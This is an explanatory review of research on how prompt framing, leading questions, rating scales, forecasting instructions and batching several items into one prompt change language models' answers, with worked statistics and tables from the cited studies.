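*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. In one, a person is considering a treatment for a chronic condition. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

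The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. It reversed between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases, so counting only reversals would have missed nearly all of the effect. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording therefore made the advice more cautious in at least 92% of the changed cases. The rate of change ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%.

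The team also rewrote some of the prompts in a conversational style and ran them three times on three of the models. Repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time. The rewriting made little difference to the framing effect. With matched runs, the gain and loss frames produced different advice in 36.8% of cases under the original templates and 34.2% under the conversational ones. Loss wording raised the model's risk rating by 0.363 points on a five-point scale under both. In the formula, the paraphrase changed $e_w$ and left $b_f$ unchanged.

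Instructing the models to identify both probabilities and ignore the phrasing reduced the changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced them to 6.7%. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, stating both makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so the answers can differ only through random variation between runs. The lower rate doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to framing or that its advice is good. Rewriting the odds this way is still useful in practice, because a program can do it before the prompt reaches the model.

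*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) used a classic psychology problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe option saves 200 for certain, and the risky one has a 1-in-3 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the safe option as 400 certain deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote three similar problems about money, equipment and forest land, made gain and loss versions of all four, and ran each version 30 times per model. In some conditions the model could first read up to two, three or four information cards about the options.

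| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards (%) | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards (%) | Gap, no cards (points) | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 36 | 66 |

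(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) The cards seem to help most models, but this is weak evidence that information reduces framing effects, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. Most models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so anything that favours it can only make them choose it more often under loss wording, which narrows the gap. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's gap widened.

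Loss wording made these models more willing to gamble, but it made the advice in the study by Zhang and colleagues more cautious. This is probably because the unfavourable words describe different options. In the disease problem, they describe the 400 certain deaths under the safe option. In the advice scenarios, they describe the proposed action's chance of failure, and doing nothing has no stated odds. Knowing only that a prompt uses loss wording isn't enough to predict whether it will make the response more or less cautious.

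Reasoning before answering may make a model less sensitive to gain and loss wording in some of these tasks. Chandramouli and Gernand had all six of their models answer directly. They cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which this wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, each changed its advice in about a third of the cases that Zhang and colleagues tested. A model that works through the disease problem will find that both options save 200 people on average, but no such calculation settles whether someone should take a treatment with a 60% chance of working, because the answer also depends on what that person values.

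### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can also name one of the possible answers. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses texts from law, finance, medicine and household robotics, with correct answers set by experts. In one text, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks which office to file against. The correct category is "courts", but the model may be asked either "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?"

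When nine open models chose among four options, they scored 55% to 62% on a neutral question, 70% to 90% on questions meant to favour the right answer, and 48% to 62% on questions meant to favour a wrong one. The last range understates the effect because it averages over three kinds of question, and the published template for one of them gives a misleading reason but still names the correct answer (for example, "Is this a courts question, based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store"). Mistral 7B scored 85.2% on that kind, well above any model's score on the neutral question. When the question simply named an option, Mistral 7B scored 87.9% if the option was right and 27.5% if it was wrong. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.3% and 61.0%, so the named option affected the larger model much less.

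Models may have scored high on questions with a misleading reason because they agreed with the option in the question, which happened to be correct. This is a simpler explanation than that of Kim and colleagues, who take the scores as a sign that models resist false premises.

They also counted how often a model answered every version of a question correctly. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was right on 59.7% of the individual multiple-choice questions and got every version right for 35.2% of the texts. If its errors were independent, it would almost never get all of the roughly 33 versions for a text right. Evidently, Phi-4 answers correctly about some texts however the question is asked, but on many others some versions can lead it to a wrong answer. Gemma 3 4B got every version right for only 1.4% of texts.

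The yes-or-no results look worse, since no model got every version right for any text. But they are harder to interpret because half the questions were negative, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", and people also disagree about what a bare "no" means in reply.

#### "More" and "less" in arithmetic

In arithmetic problems, the framing of the question is not evidence about the answer. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 pairs of short word problems about two people. The models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral, some asked a direct question, such as whether Person A spent more, and some included a remark, such as "Person A often spends more".

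The researchers measured errors separately for each answer $y$:

$$\text{DirErr}(y) = \frac{\text{cases where the model wrongly answers } y}{\text{cases where } y \text{ is wrong}}$$

"More" was the correct answer in 87 scenarios and the wrong one in the other 213. With a neutral prompt at the start, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered "more" in 56 of those 213 scenarios (26%), while the small model Qwen2.5 3B did so in 93% of them. Models can therefore favour one answer even without a cue. Wrong "equal" answers were rare under neutral prompts, but mentioning "equal" raised their rate to as much as 94%.

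The paper concludes that a comparative word in the prompt makes models more likely to answer with that word. Most of the models fit this pattern, but the detailed figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 do not. Its wrong "more" answers fell from 26% to 20% when the prompt began by asking whether one person spent more, and rose to 51% when the prompt included a remark containing "less". The remark may have had this effect because it describes Person A, while the answer describes Person B. If Person A often spends less, Person B presumably spends more. The model may have responded to the meaning of the remark instead of the word, which is still a mistake because the numbers in the problem determine the answer.

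Letting the models reason freely brought most error rates below 30%. When they had to put the reasoning and the answer into JSON, they often calculated correctly but then copied the comparison word from the prompt. For example, a model would write that Person A spends less than Person B when the expected label was "more". The scoring program counted this as wrong, so part of the measured bias is an artefact of the kind Hua and colleagues described.

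### The rating scale

Anyone who asks a model to score texts also has to choose the numbers. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and either included negative numbers or did not. To compare them, they converted each rating $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ into a score between 0 and 1:

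$$z = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

Changing one feature of the scale moved the score by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts into a different third of the range. Rounding accounts for some of this movement. A three-point scale of whole numbers allows only scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and rounding evenly spread scores to the nearest of these would move them by 0.125 on average. The measured difference between decimals and whole numbers was 0.146 on three-point scales, so rounding could explain most of it. On 21-point scales the measured difference was 0.078, and rounding would explain only about 0.013 of it. The three open models also sampled at temperature 1, which adds random variation between runs.

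Rounding and noise cannot explain the toxicity results. With decimals allowed, 47% to 52% of comments landed in the top third on scales with negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% did on scales without them. If a model gives a mildly toxic comment a 2, the rating converts to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 but to 0.7, which is in the top third, on a scale from −5 to +5. The models seem to have used zero to mean "not toxic", even though the prompt assigned that meaning to the lowest number. A website that removed every comment in the top third would remove at least twice as many if it used a scale with negative numbers.

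People read scales in a similar way. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, apparently because a negative number suggests the opposite of a quality rather than just its absence. Toxicity has no opposite, so they recommend rating it on scales without negative numbers. The scale had much less effect on the models' ratings of political leaning and sentiment, which do have opposites. A detailed rubric barely changed the models' sensitivity to the scale, and longer reasoning reduced it only slightly.

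### Instructions for forecasting

Many users try to improve a model's forecasts by telling it how to think. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 such prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models forecast 100 yes-or-no events that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. "Base Rate First" asked how often similar events had happened and told the model to adjust from there. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. "Tipping" promised a tip of up to $100, which was larger the further the forecast was from 50%.

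The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. In their preregistered analysis, they subtracted the control prompt's score for the same question and model from each forecast's score. They then estimated the average difference for each prompt, allowing for differences between questions and models and correcting for the number of comparisons.

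Only two prompts differed reliably from the control, and both made forecasts worse. "Bayesian Reasoning", which asked the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of information, raised the Brier score by 0.030. "Propose-Evaluate-Select", which asked for five candidate answers and a choice among them, raised it by 0.033. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" improved the score the most, by 0.014, but this could easily have been chance. A simpler preregistered test found that three prompts helped, including the two about base rates and frequencies, but it did not account for many of the forecasts being about the same questions.

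A second study tested 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The only reliable effect was again harmful. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters, which asks for a series of odds ratios, raised the Brier score by 0.023.

These models had little forecasting skill for a prompt to improve. Their average Brier scores were between 0.207 and 0.227, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The result is a good reason to doubt that a clever instruction could have made a weak model forecast well in 2024. It is less informative about current models, which are much stronger.

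#### Why a steady Brier score can hide large changes

As with accuracy, changes in individual forecasts can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model forecasts two events, and only the first happens.

| | Prompt A | Squared error | Prompt B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 (happened) | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Event 2 (did not happen) | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | 70% | 0.20 | 30% | 0.20 |

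Prompt B lowers both forecasts by 40 points, and the Brier score stays at 0.20. In general, if a forecast $p$ moves by $d$ and the outcome is $o$, its squared error changes by

$$d^2 + 2d(p-o)$$

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative whenever the forecast moves towards the outcome. Here the two changes, +0.32 and −0.32, cancel. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the first event would still act very differently at 80% than at 40%.

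The forecasts that Schoenegger and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. "Simulated Debate" improved the Brier score by only 0.008 on average in the simpler analysis, but the change in score for individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.147. A change of that size occurs when a forecast moves from 50% to 68% and the event happens. Even asking the model to repeat the question before answering gave a standard deviation of 0.097. Some of this variation is random noise between runs, since each prompt was run only once per question and model. The average forecast also differed between prompts. In the second study, it was 38.4% with the prompt combining base rates and frequencies and 50% with the odds-ratio prompt.

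The direction of these shifts may explain some of the apparent gains. In the first study, the frequency and base-rate prompts had the lowest mean forecasts, about 43%, against 45% for the control, and they also ranked first and second for accuracy. If most of the 100 events did not happen, any instruction that lowered the forecasts would tend to improve the score. The same instruction could worsen it on questions where most of the events happened.

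### Is there an opinion to measure?

Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, and exam answers against a key, but answers to questions about values can't be checked in either way. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared four model families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of statements about politics and values. It measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that gave the model's most common answer, calculated for each item and type of prompt change. Consistency averaged 0.849 for the factual questions and 0.787 for the opinion statements.

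| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Answers to opinion questions were least stable, compared with answers to factual questions, when the layout or the presentation of the options changed. Replacing words with near-synonyms affected both kinds of question about equally.

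The figures for option order need caution because Kamal and colleagues do not clearly explain whether they matched shuffled options to the originals, as they did with replacement labels. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent because that option's letter kept changing. Leaving out option order reduces the overall gap between facts and opinions from 0.062 to 0.046. Part of the remaining gap may come from the answer scales, since a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a switch between two unrelated answers on an exam.

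A more direct test is to ask about the same action in opposite ways. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, with statements that the people involved "should" or "should not" take an action. They counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Measured this way, support among four small open models rose from 24% to 77% when the wording changed from "should" to "should not".

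The raw answers suggest that this apparent change of mind came from the small models rejecting most statements, whether worded positively or negatively. They agreed with 24% of the positive statements and 23% of the negative ones. Rejecting both versions is consistent if an action is allowed but not required, but human coders found that view in only 1 of 198 responses. They also found that 13% of responses gave reasoning that contradicted the stated decision, and that a forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" overstated real support by 38%. The commercial models were mostly more stable, though several still shifted substantially.

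For the small models, averaging the two versions gives about 50% support. A model that firmly supported half of the actions and firmly opposed the rest would also average 50%, but it would support the same actions under both wordings. This difference is visible only when the answers are compared dilemma by dilemma. If a model rejects both statements about the same action, its answers provide no usable opinion on it.

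## Asking questions one at a time or together

Unlike the experiments on wording and framing, experiments on the query protocol keep each question the same and vary what else the prompt contains. Anyone with many items to process has to choose whether to ask about them one at a time or together. Putting 25 comments into one prompt, for example, means paying for the instructions once instead of 25 times. The same choice comes up when a model predicts several points on a curve or fills in a whole questionnaire as one simulated respondent.

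### What each answer depends on

Suppose an analyst has $k$ questions $q_1,\dots,q_k$ and some shared instructions and background $c$. With one-at-a-time querying, each answer $y_j$ depends only on $c$ and its own question, so the probability of a whole set of answers is a product of separate terms:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}p(y_j\mid c,q_j)$$

With joint querying, the model writes the answers one after another in a single completion, and each term has a longer condition:

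$$p(y_1,\dots,y_k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}p(y_j\mid c,q_1,\dots,q_k,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The other questions can therefore affect an answer in two ways, through their own text and through the answers the model has already written. The formula allows this dependence but does not require it, because a model that ignored the other questions would answer the same way under both protocols.

"Independent" here means only that the random draws are unrelated once the prompts are fixed. Twenty separate answers can still all be too high because the same biased model produced them, and a change to the shared instructions could move all of them at once.

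### What dependence does to a total

Suppose the analyst predicts the change in sales at 20 shops and adds up the predictions. The variance of a sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j Y_j\Big)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(Y_i,Y_j)$$

If 20 predictions each have a standard deviation of 1 and the draws are independent, their total has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.5. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the covariances of the 190 pairs add 2 × 190 × 0.3 = 114 to the variance, which becomes 134, and the standard deviation rises to 11.6. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would report a 95% range of about ±9 instead of ±23. These 20 correlated predictions estimate an average about as precisely as three independent ones.

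The same correlation helps with comparisons. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two independent predictions has a standard deviation of 1.41. With a correlation of 0.3, this falls to 1.18, because whatever raises both predictions cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Someone who only wants to rank the shops may therefore do better by asking about them together.

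Correlated answers can also be more realistic. Sales at 20 shops rise and fall together with the economy, so separate draws will make the total look more certain than it is. A joint completion can correct for this if its answers are correlated in much the same way as real sales. But if the answers are correlated only because the first one set the level for the rest, the wider spread in the total is not evidence about the shops' sales.

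### The same items in different batches

Most batched work has no such link between items. A comment's harmfulness, for example, does not depend on the other comments in the file. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call a model's verdicts separable if each item gets the same verdict regardless of which other items share the prompt and where it appears among them. They tested for separability on three tasks with 2,000 items each. Models graded the harm in social media comments on a five-level scale and marked students' short answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They also guessed reviewers' star ratings from the text of their reviews.

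The researchers had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 items, both one at a time and in batches of 25, using greedy decoding. They split the items into batches at random three times and counted how many yes-or-no decisions (harmful or not, correct or not, four stars or more) changed from one split to another. For comparison, they kept one set of batches fixed and made trivial changes to the prompts, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction.

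On the harm and grading tasks, dividing the items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, while the trivial change with the largest effect changed 4.2% to 8.4%. In the grading task, one student correctly wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". The smallest model marked this correct when it graded the answer alone, partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third. Renaming the labels or rewording the instruction in the first batch did not change the verdict.

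Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters did better, changing 6% to 15% of their decisions. The table gives the harm results for eight of the nine models. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a harmful comment a higher grade than a harmless one, with ties counting as half.

| Model | Changed by a new partition (%) | Changed by the largest trivial edit (%) | AUROC alone | AUROC in batches | Flagged alone (%) | Flagged in batches (%) |
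|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 0.781 | 0.777 | 58 | 60 |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 49 | 31 |
| Granite | 15.7 | 5.9 | 0.824 | 0.834 | 59 | 43 |
| GLM-4 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 0.805 | 0.772 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 0.793 | 0.804 | 62 | 61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 0.760 | 0.815 | 64 | 50 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 0.837 | 0.869 | 54 | 45 |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 66 | 49 |

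GLM-4 flagged 48% of comments whether it judged them one at a time or in batches, but its decisions differed between the two protocols on 16% of the comments. For the five smaller models, AUROC on harm and grading changed by between −0.033 and +0.010, which few people checking a pipeline would notice.

Star ratings were much more stable. A new partition changed the rating for 16% to 21% of reviews, mostly by one star on the same side of the threshold, so only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. The models performed well on this task, with an AUROC of 0.96. Batching seems to matter most when either decision on an item would be reasonable, although a model's confidence only partly identifies those items. On harm and grading, decisions made with high confidence when the model was given an item alone still changed 6% to 21% of the time.

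All nine models were open, and none is close to the current frontier. The trend with model size is also unclear. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model changed about as many harm decisions as the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Why accuracy hardly moves

For yes-or-no decisions, the flip rate follows from the errors. If a model is wrong on a share $e_A$ of items in one condition and $e_B$ in another, and wrong in both on a share $e_{AB}$, then

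$$\text{flip rate}=e_A+e_B-2e_{AB}$$

Suppose the model is wrong on 25% of items in each condition, including 18% that it gets wrong in both. Its accuracy is 75% in each, but 14% of its decisions differ between conditions. If the two sets of errors did not overlap, half the decisions would differ and the accuracy would still be 75%.

There is also a reason to expect many flips from a small disturbance. Imagine that each item has an underlying score and that the model says "harmful" when the score passes a threshold. A new batch pushes each score up or down a little, and only items closer to the threshold than the push can flip. Doubling the size of a typical push doubles the width of that zone, and so roughly doubles the flips. But it quadruples the variance, because variance is measured in squares. Flips therefore grow with the square root of the variance that the batch adds. If the scores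 follow a normal distribution and the batch contributes a small share $D$ of their variance, Xie and Alanwar show that

$$\text{flip rate}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}\,e^{-h^2/2}$$

where $h$ is the distance of the threshold from the average score, in standard deviations. With the threshold at the average, a 1% share of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions and a 10% share flips 14.4%. The loss in AUROC grows in proportion to $D$ itself, so it can be negligible while the flips are not. The same relationship makes flips hard to remove, since cutting the added variance to a quarter only halves them.

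The model assumes a normal distribution, which does not fit perfectly. The estimated share of variance depended on where the researchers put the threshold on the scale. The model's predictions of flip rates in a later experiment on majority voting were off by up to 2.2 percentage points.

### Order, slot and membership

A new random partition changes three things for an item: which other items share its prompt (its membership), the order of those items, and the item's own position (its slot). To separate the three, the researchers built batches that changed only some of them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on harm:

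| What changed | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Order of the other items | 9.3 |
| Order and the item's slot | 12.8 |
| Order and the other items themselves | 13.0 |
| All three | 14.9 |

The second and last rows differ only in whether the other items are new, so replacing those items accounts for 2.1 of the 14.9 points. Comparing the last two rows in the same way shows that the item's slot accounts for 1.9 points. Most of the rest comes from the order of the neighbouring items. The 9.3% figure is slightly too low because a fifth of the items in that test were in the first slot, where changes are rare.

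On the scale of the underlying scores, order accounted for 42% to 69% of the variance between partitions across the five smaller models and two tasks, and slot for 9% to 32%. In a later run that graded every batch in nine orders, membership accounted for 11% to 22%. Xie and Alanwar had fixed a measure of membership in advance, which gave 22% to 44%, but they found that it overweighted the first slot. With the weights corrected, the test they had set for membership gave a borderline result.

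When the other items changed places, 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other slots tested. This difference is a clue to how the effect works, because the model has read every item when it writes its first verdict but has not yet written any others.

### Editing the verdicts and the texts

To test the two routes separately, the researchers stopped a completion just before the model wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited what came before and let the model continue. In one version they replaced the earlier verdicts with those from a batch of different items and kept the texts. In another they replaced the texts of the neighbouring items and kept the verdicts.

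Replacing only the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%, so both contribute to the effect. Replacing both together changed 9% to 22%, less than the sum of the two. One reason is that replacing only one leaves verdicts that do not match the texts above them, and this mismatch made the model less certain. The separate figures therefore probably overstate how much the verdicts and the texts each affect decisions in an ordinary batch.

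The content of the earlier verdicts matters too. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts the model gives when it judges the same items alone changed 2% to 12%. Unusual leniency or harshness in early verdicts can therefore carry over to later items. *Batch Prompting* (2023), which introduced the technique, suggested that mistakes early in a batch could spread to the rest. But earlier answers can also help, and *Auto-Demo Prompting* (2024) uses them as worked examples for later questions.

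### What voting can remove

If order causes most of the changes, running each batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict for each item should reduce them. Lin and colleagues proposed this method, called BatchPrompt, in 2024. Xie and Alanwar measured how well it works by comparing the majority verdicts from two different partitions. They found that 71% to 76% of the flips remained with three orders, 60% to 69% with five, and 52% to 60% with nine. Running nine orders costs nine times as much as running one, which uses up most or all of the saving from batching.

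Voting over several orders of a batch leaves some flips partly because reordering does not change which items are in the batch, so the effect of membership remains. Even if membership had no effect, the paper's model implies that nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips, because of the square-root relationship. A majority vote also loses information, because it counts a narrow verdict and a clear one equally.

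Taking a majority vote over batches with different members also removes the effect of membership, but the result still differs from the model's verdict on an item judged alone. One random batch disagreed with the single-item verdict on 10.9% to 19.8% of harm and grading decisions, and the majority of fifteen random batches still disagreed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Joint querying therefore shifts some items in a consistent direction, as framing does, and averaging over batches does not correct the shift. Adjusting the threshold so that batches flagged as many items as single-item grading lowered the average disagreement only from 12.6% to 10.4%.

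### Shifts that depend on the mix of items

Researchers reviewing a scientific literature often have to read thousands of abstracts to find the few relevant studies. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested two models on this task for five software engineering reviews, giving them abstracts either one at a time or in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

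Some of GPT-5-mini's changes may be ordinary noise. When its batch prompts included one extra sentence giving the share of relevant studies, up to 9.3% of its decisions changed. The same sentence changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, so noise is a less likely explanation for Llama's changes.

In one review, 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant. Batching raised Llama's F2 score, which gives more weight to finding relevant studies than to avoiding irrelevant ones, from 0.37 to 0.46, although 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. Judging by these figures, Llama found 29 relevant studies it had missed before, missed 13 it had found before, and newly included 72 irrelevant ones. A reviewer might well accept reading 72 extra abstracts to gain a net 16 relevant studies, so the higher score isn't misleading for this purpose, though it doesn't show that 13 relevant studies were lost.

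In the four reviews where 3% to 17% of studies were relevant, batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, a more balanced review where 53% were relevant, it lowered the share by 25.3 points. Llama may be drifting towards including a middling share of each batch, but with only one balanced review, this is a guess. GPT-5-mini also included fewer studies in the balanced review, but showed no clear pattern in the others. Telling the models the true share of relevant studies did not correct the drift in the balanced review.

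A filter tested on a balanced sample could therefore behave differently on real data, where relevant items are rare. If a model does tend to mark a certain number of items per batch as relevant, its answers within a batch will also be negatively correlated, so the total marked relevant will vary less than it would if the answers were independent.

### Is the single-item answer the right one?

Xie and Alanwar found little support for treating every difference from the single-item verdict as an error. When the majority of fifteen batches disagreed with the single-item verdict, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, and 83% of the time in one of those four. After they adjusted the thresholds, the single-item verdict differed from the majority of the other verdicts on 10.4% of items, about as often as a typical batch did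 (11.0%).

The single-item verdict also depends on its prompt. Rewording the instruction changed 3.1% to 8.3% of single-item decisions on harm and grading. The verdict still provides a fixed reference, because anyone can reproduce it without knowing which other items were in the file, and two people with identical comments will get the same verdict, apart from numerical noise.

Batching raised the larger models' AUROC on harm by 0.011 to 0.057, and this seems to be largely because there were fewer ties. These models put 36% to 52% of comments on the same level when they graded them one at a time, but only 21% to 39% in batches. Reading other comments apparently led them to use more of the scale. Fewer ties raise AUROC even if the model's underlying judgement is no better. When the grade was instead an average calculated from the probabilities of all five levels, which has no ties, batching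 changed AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.012 across harm and grading. Batching can therefore help someone who sees only the written grade, but someone who can read the probabilities can get much the same benefit by calculating the average.

### The case for batching

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, recommend the opposite, putting several texts and questions in each prompt. Social scientists usually send one text and one coding question per prompt, so labelling 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 calls. With 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt, it takes 4,000. They estimate that this reduces the bill for 100,000 tweets from about $337 to less than $50 with a mid-priced model.

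One study tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with up to 1,000 tweets in each prompt. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 points of accuracy with one, and token costs fell by more than 80%. With 250 or more tweets per prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points, partly because many of their replies were unreadable. On one of the study's four questions, which asked for a tweet's topic, several models became more accurate as batches grew, possibly because seeing other tweets helped them distinguish the topics.

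The number of questions a prompt can hold before accuracy drops depends on the task and the model. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, found that three Qwen3 models kept their accuracy with fewer than 16 news stories or fewer than 8 mathematics problems per prompt. With larger batches, accuracy fell sharply, especially for the smallest model.

These accuracy results are compatible with the flip rates. Pipal and colleagues used the same shuffle of the tweets throughout and ran each condition once, so they did not measure how many labels would change in a different shuffle. They argue that the error from batching is tolerable because it is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6% to 21%. But this compares a net loss of accuracy with a rate of disagreement on individual tweets. The right figure to compare with human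 disagreement is the flip rate, which nobody has published for these tweets and models. On harm and grading, the flip rate was 11% to 22% for the smaller open models, about the same as or higher than the human disagreement.

As with rewording, flips that cancel out don't change overall accuracy, but they still matter to a student whose answer is graded or a user whose comment is removed. A researcher estimating the share of harmful comments also needs to check more than accuracy. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when asked about them one at a time and 31% when asked in batches, yet its AUROC hardly changed.

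Smaller batches reduce the effect of asking questions together but don't eliminate it. *Batch Prompting* recommended three or four items per prompt because accuracy held up well at that size. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, 9% to 16% of harm and grading decisions differed when items were judged in batches of five instead of one at a time, compared with 12% to 23% for batches of fifty.

### Paying less for separate prompts

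Most of the saving from batching comes from not repeating the instructions. Xu and colleagues found that instructions made up 59.5% of the total cost with one news story per prompt and 8.4% with 16, which implies that the total cost per story fell by 56%. For mathematics problems, the share fell from 90.1% with one problem per prompt to 53.2% with eight, which implies that the total cost per problem fell by 79%.

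Caching the shared prefix gives much of the saving from batching without mixing the items. The provider stores its computations for the text at the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Suppose the instructions have 2,000 tokens, each item has 100, and a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price. After the first prompt, the input for each item costs as much as 300 uncached tokens instead of 2,100.

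| Protocol | Cost per item, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | 2,000 + 100 = 2,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached instructions | 200 + 100 = 300 |
| 25 items per prompt, no cache | 80 + 100 = 180 |
| 25 items per prompt, cached instructions | 8 + 100 = 108 |

Caching alone saves 86% here, and batching without a cache saves 91%. The calculation uses Xie and Alanwar's formula and leaves out output tokens and the one-time charge for storing the prefix. Caching requires all the shared text to come before the item, so a prompt that ends with "How harmful is this comment?" needs rearranging. Commercial providers cache only prefixes above a minimum length, between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so batching may still be much cheaper when the instructions are short. People who run a model on their own hardware can reuse prefixes of any length with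 almost no overhead.

### Sharing a server is different from sharing a prompt

Engineers also use "batch" for requests that a server processes at the same time. The model answers each of these requests without using the text of the others. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes several questions about one document, builds a separate token sequence for each question and runs all the sequences through the model at once. The answers' probabilities still follow the product formula for separate questions.

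The remaining source of variation is the rounding noise that Thinking Machines traced to batch size. Xie and Alanwar measured it by sending the same 25-item prompts to the processor one at a time instead of in groups, which changed 0.5% to 2.1% of harm and grading decisions. Switching to a different type of processor changed 0.4% to 2.8%. Both ranges are well below the 11% to 22% for a new partition.

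A user who sends several questions in one request cannot see which design a service uses, but can test for it. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Each test repeated a question about the same text while changing the other questions in the request, and a model passed if its probabilities moved by no more than 0.05. Nineteen models passed every test. The table gives the pass rates of the other two.

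| Change to the request | OpenThai-SystemOne (%) | Bespoke-Nimble-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked alone | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Order of questions reversed | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Same question asked twice | 66.7 | 100 |
| Other questions replaced | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Different number of questions | 100 | 58.3 |

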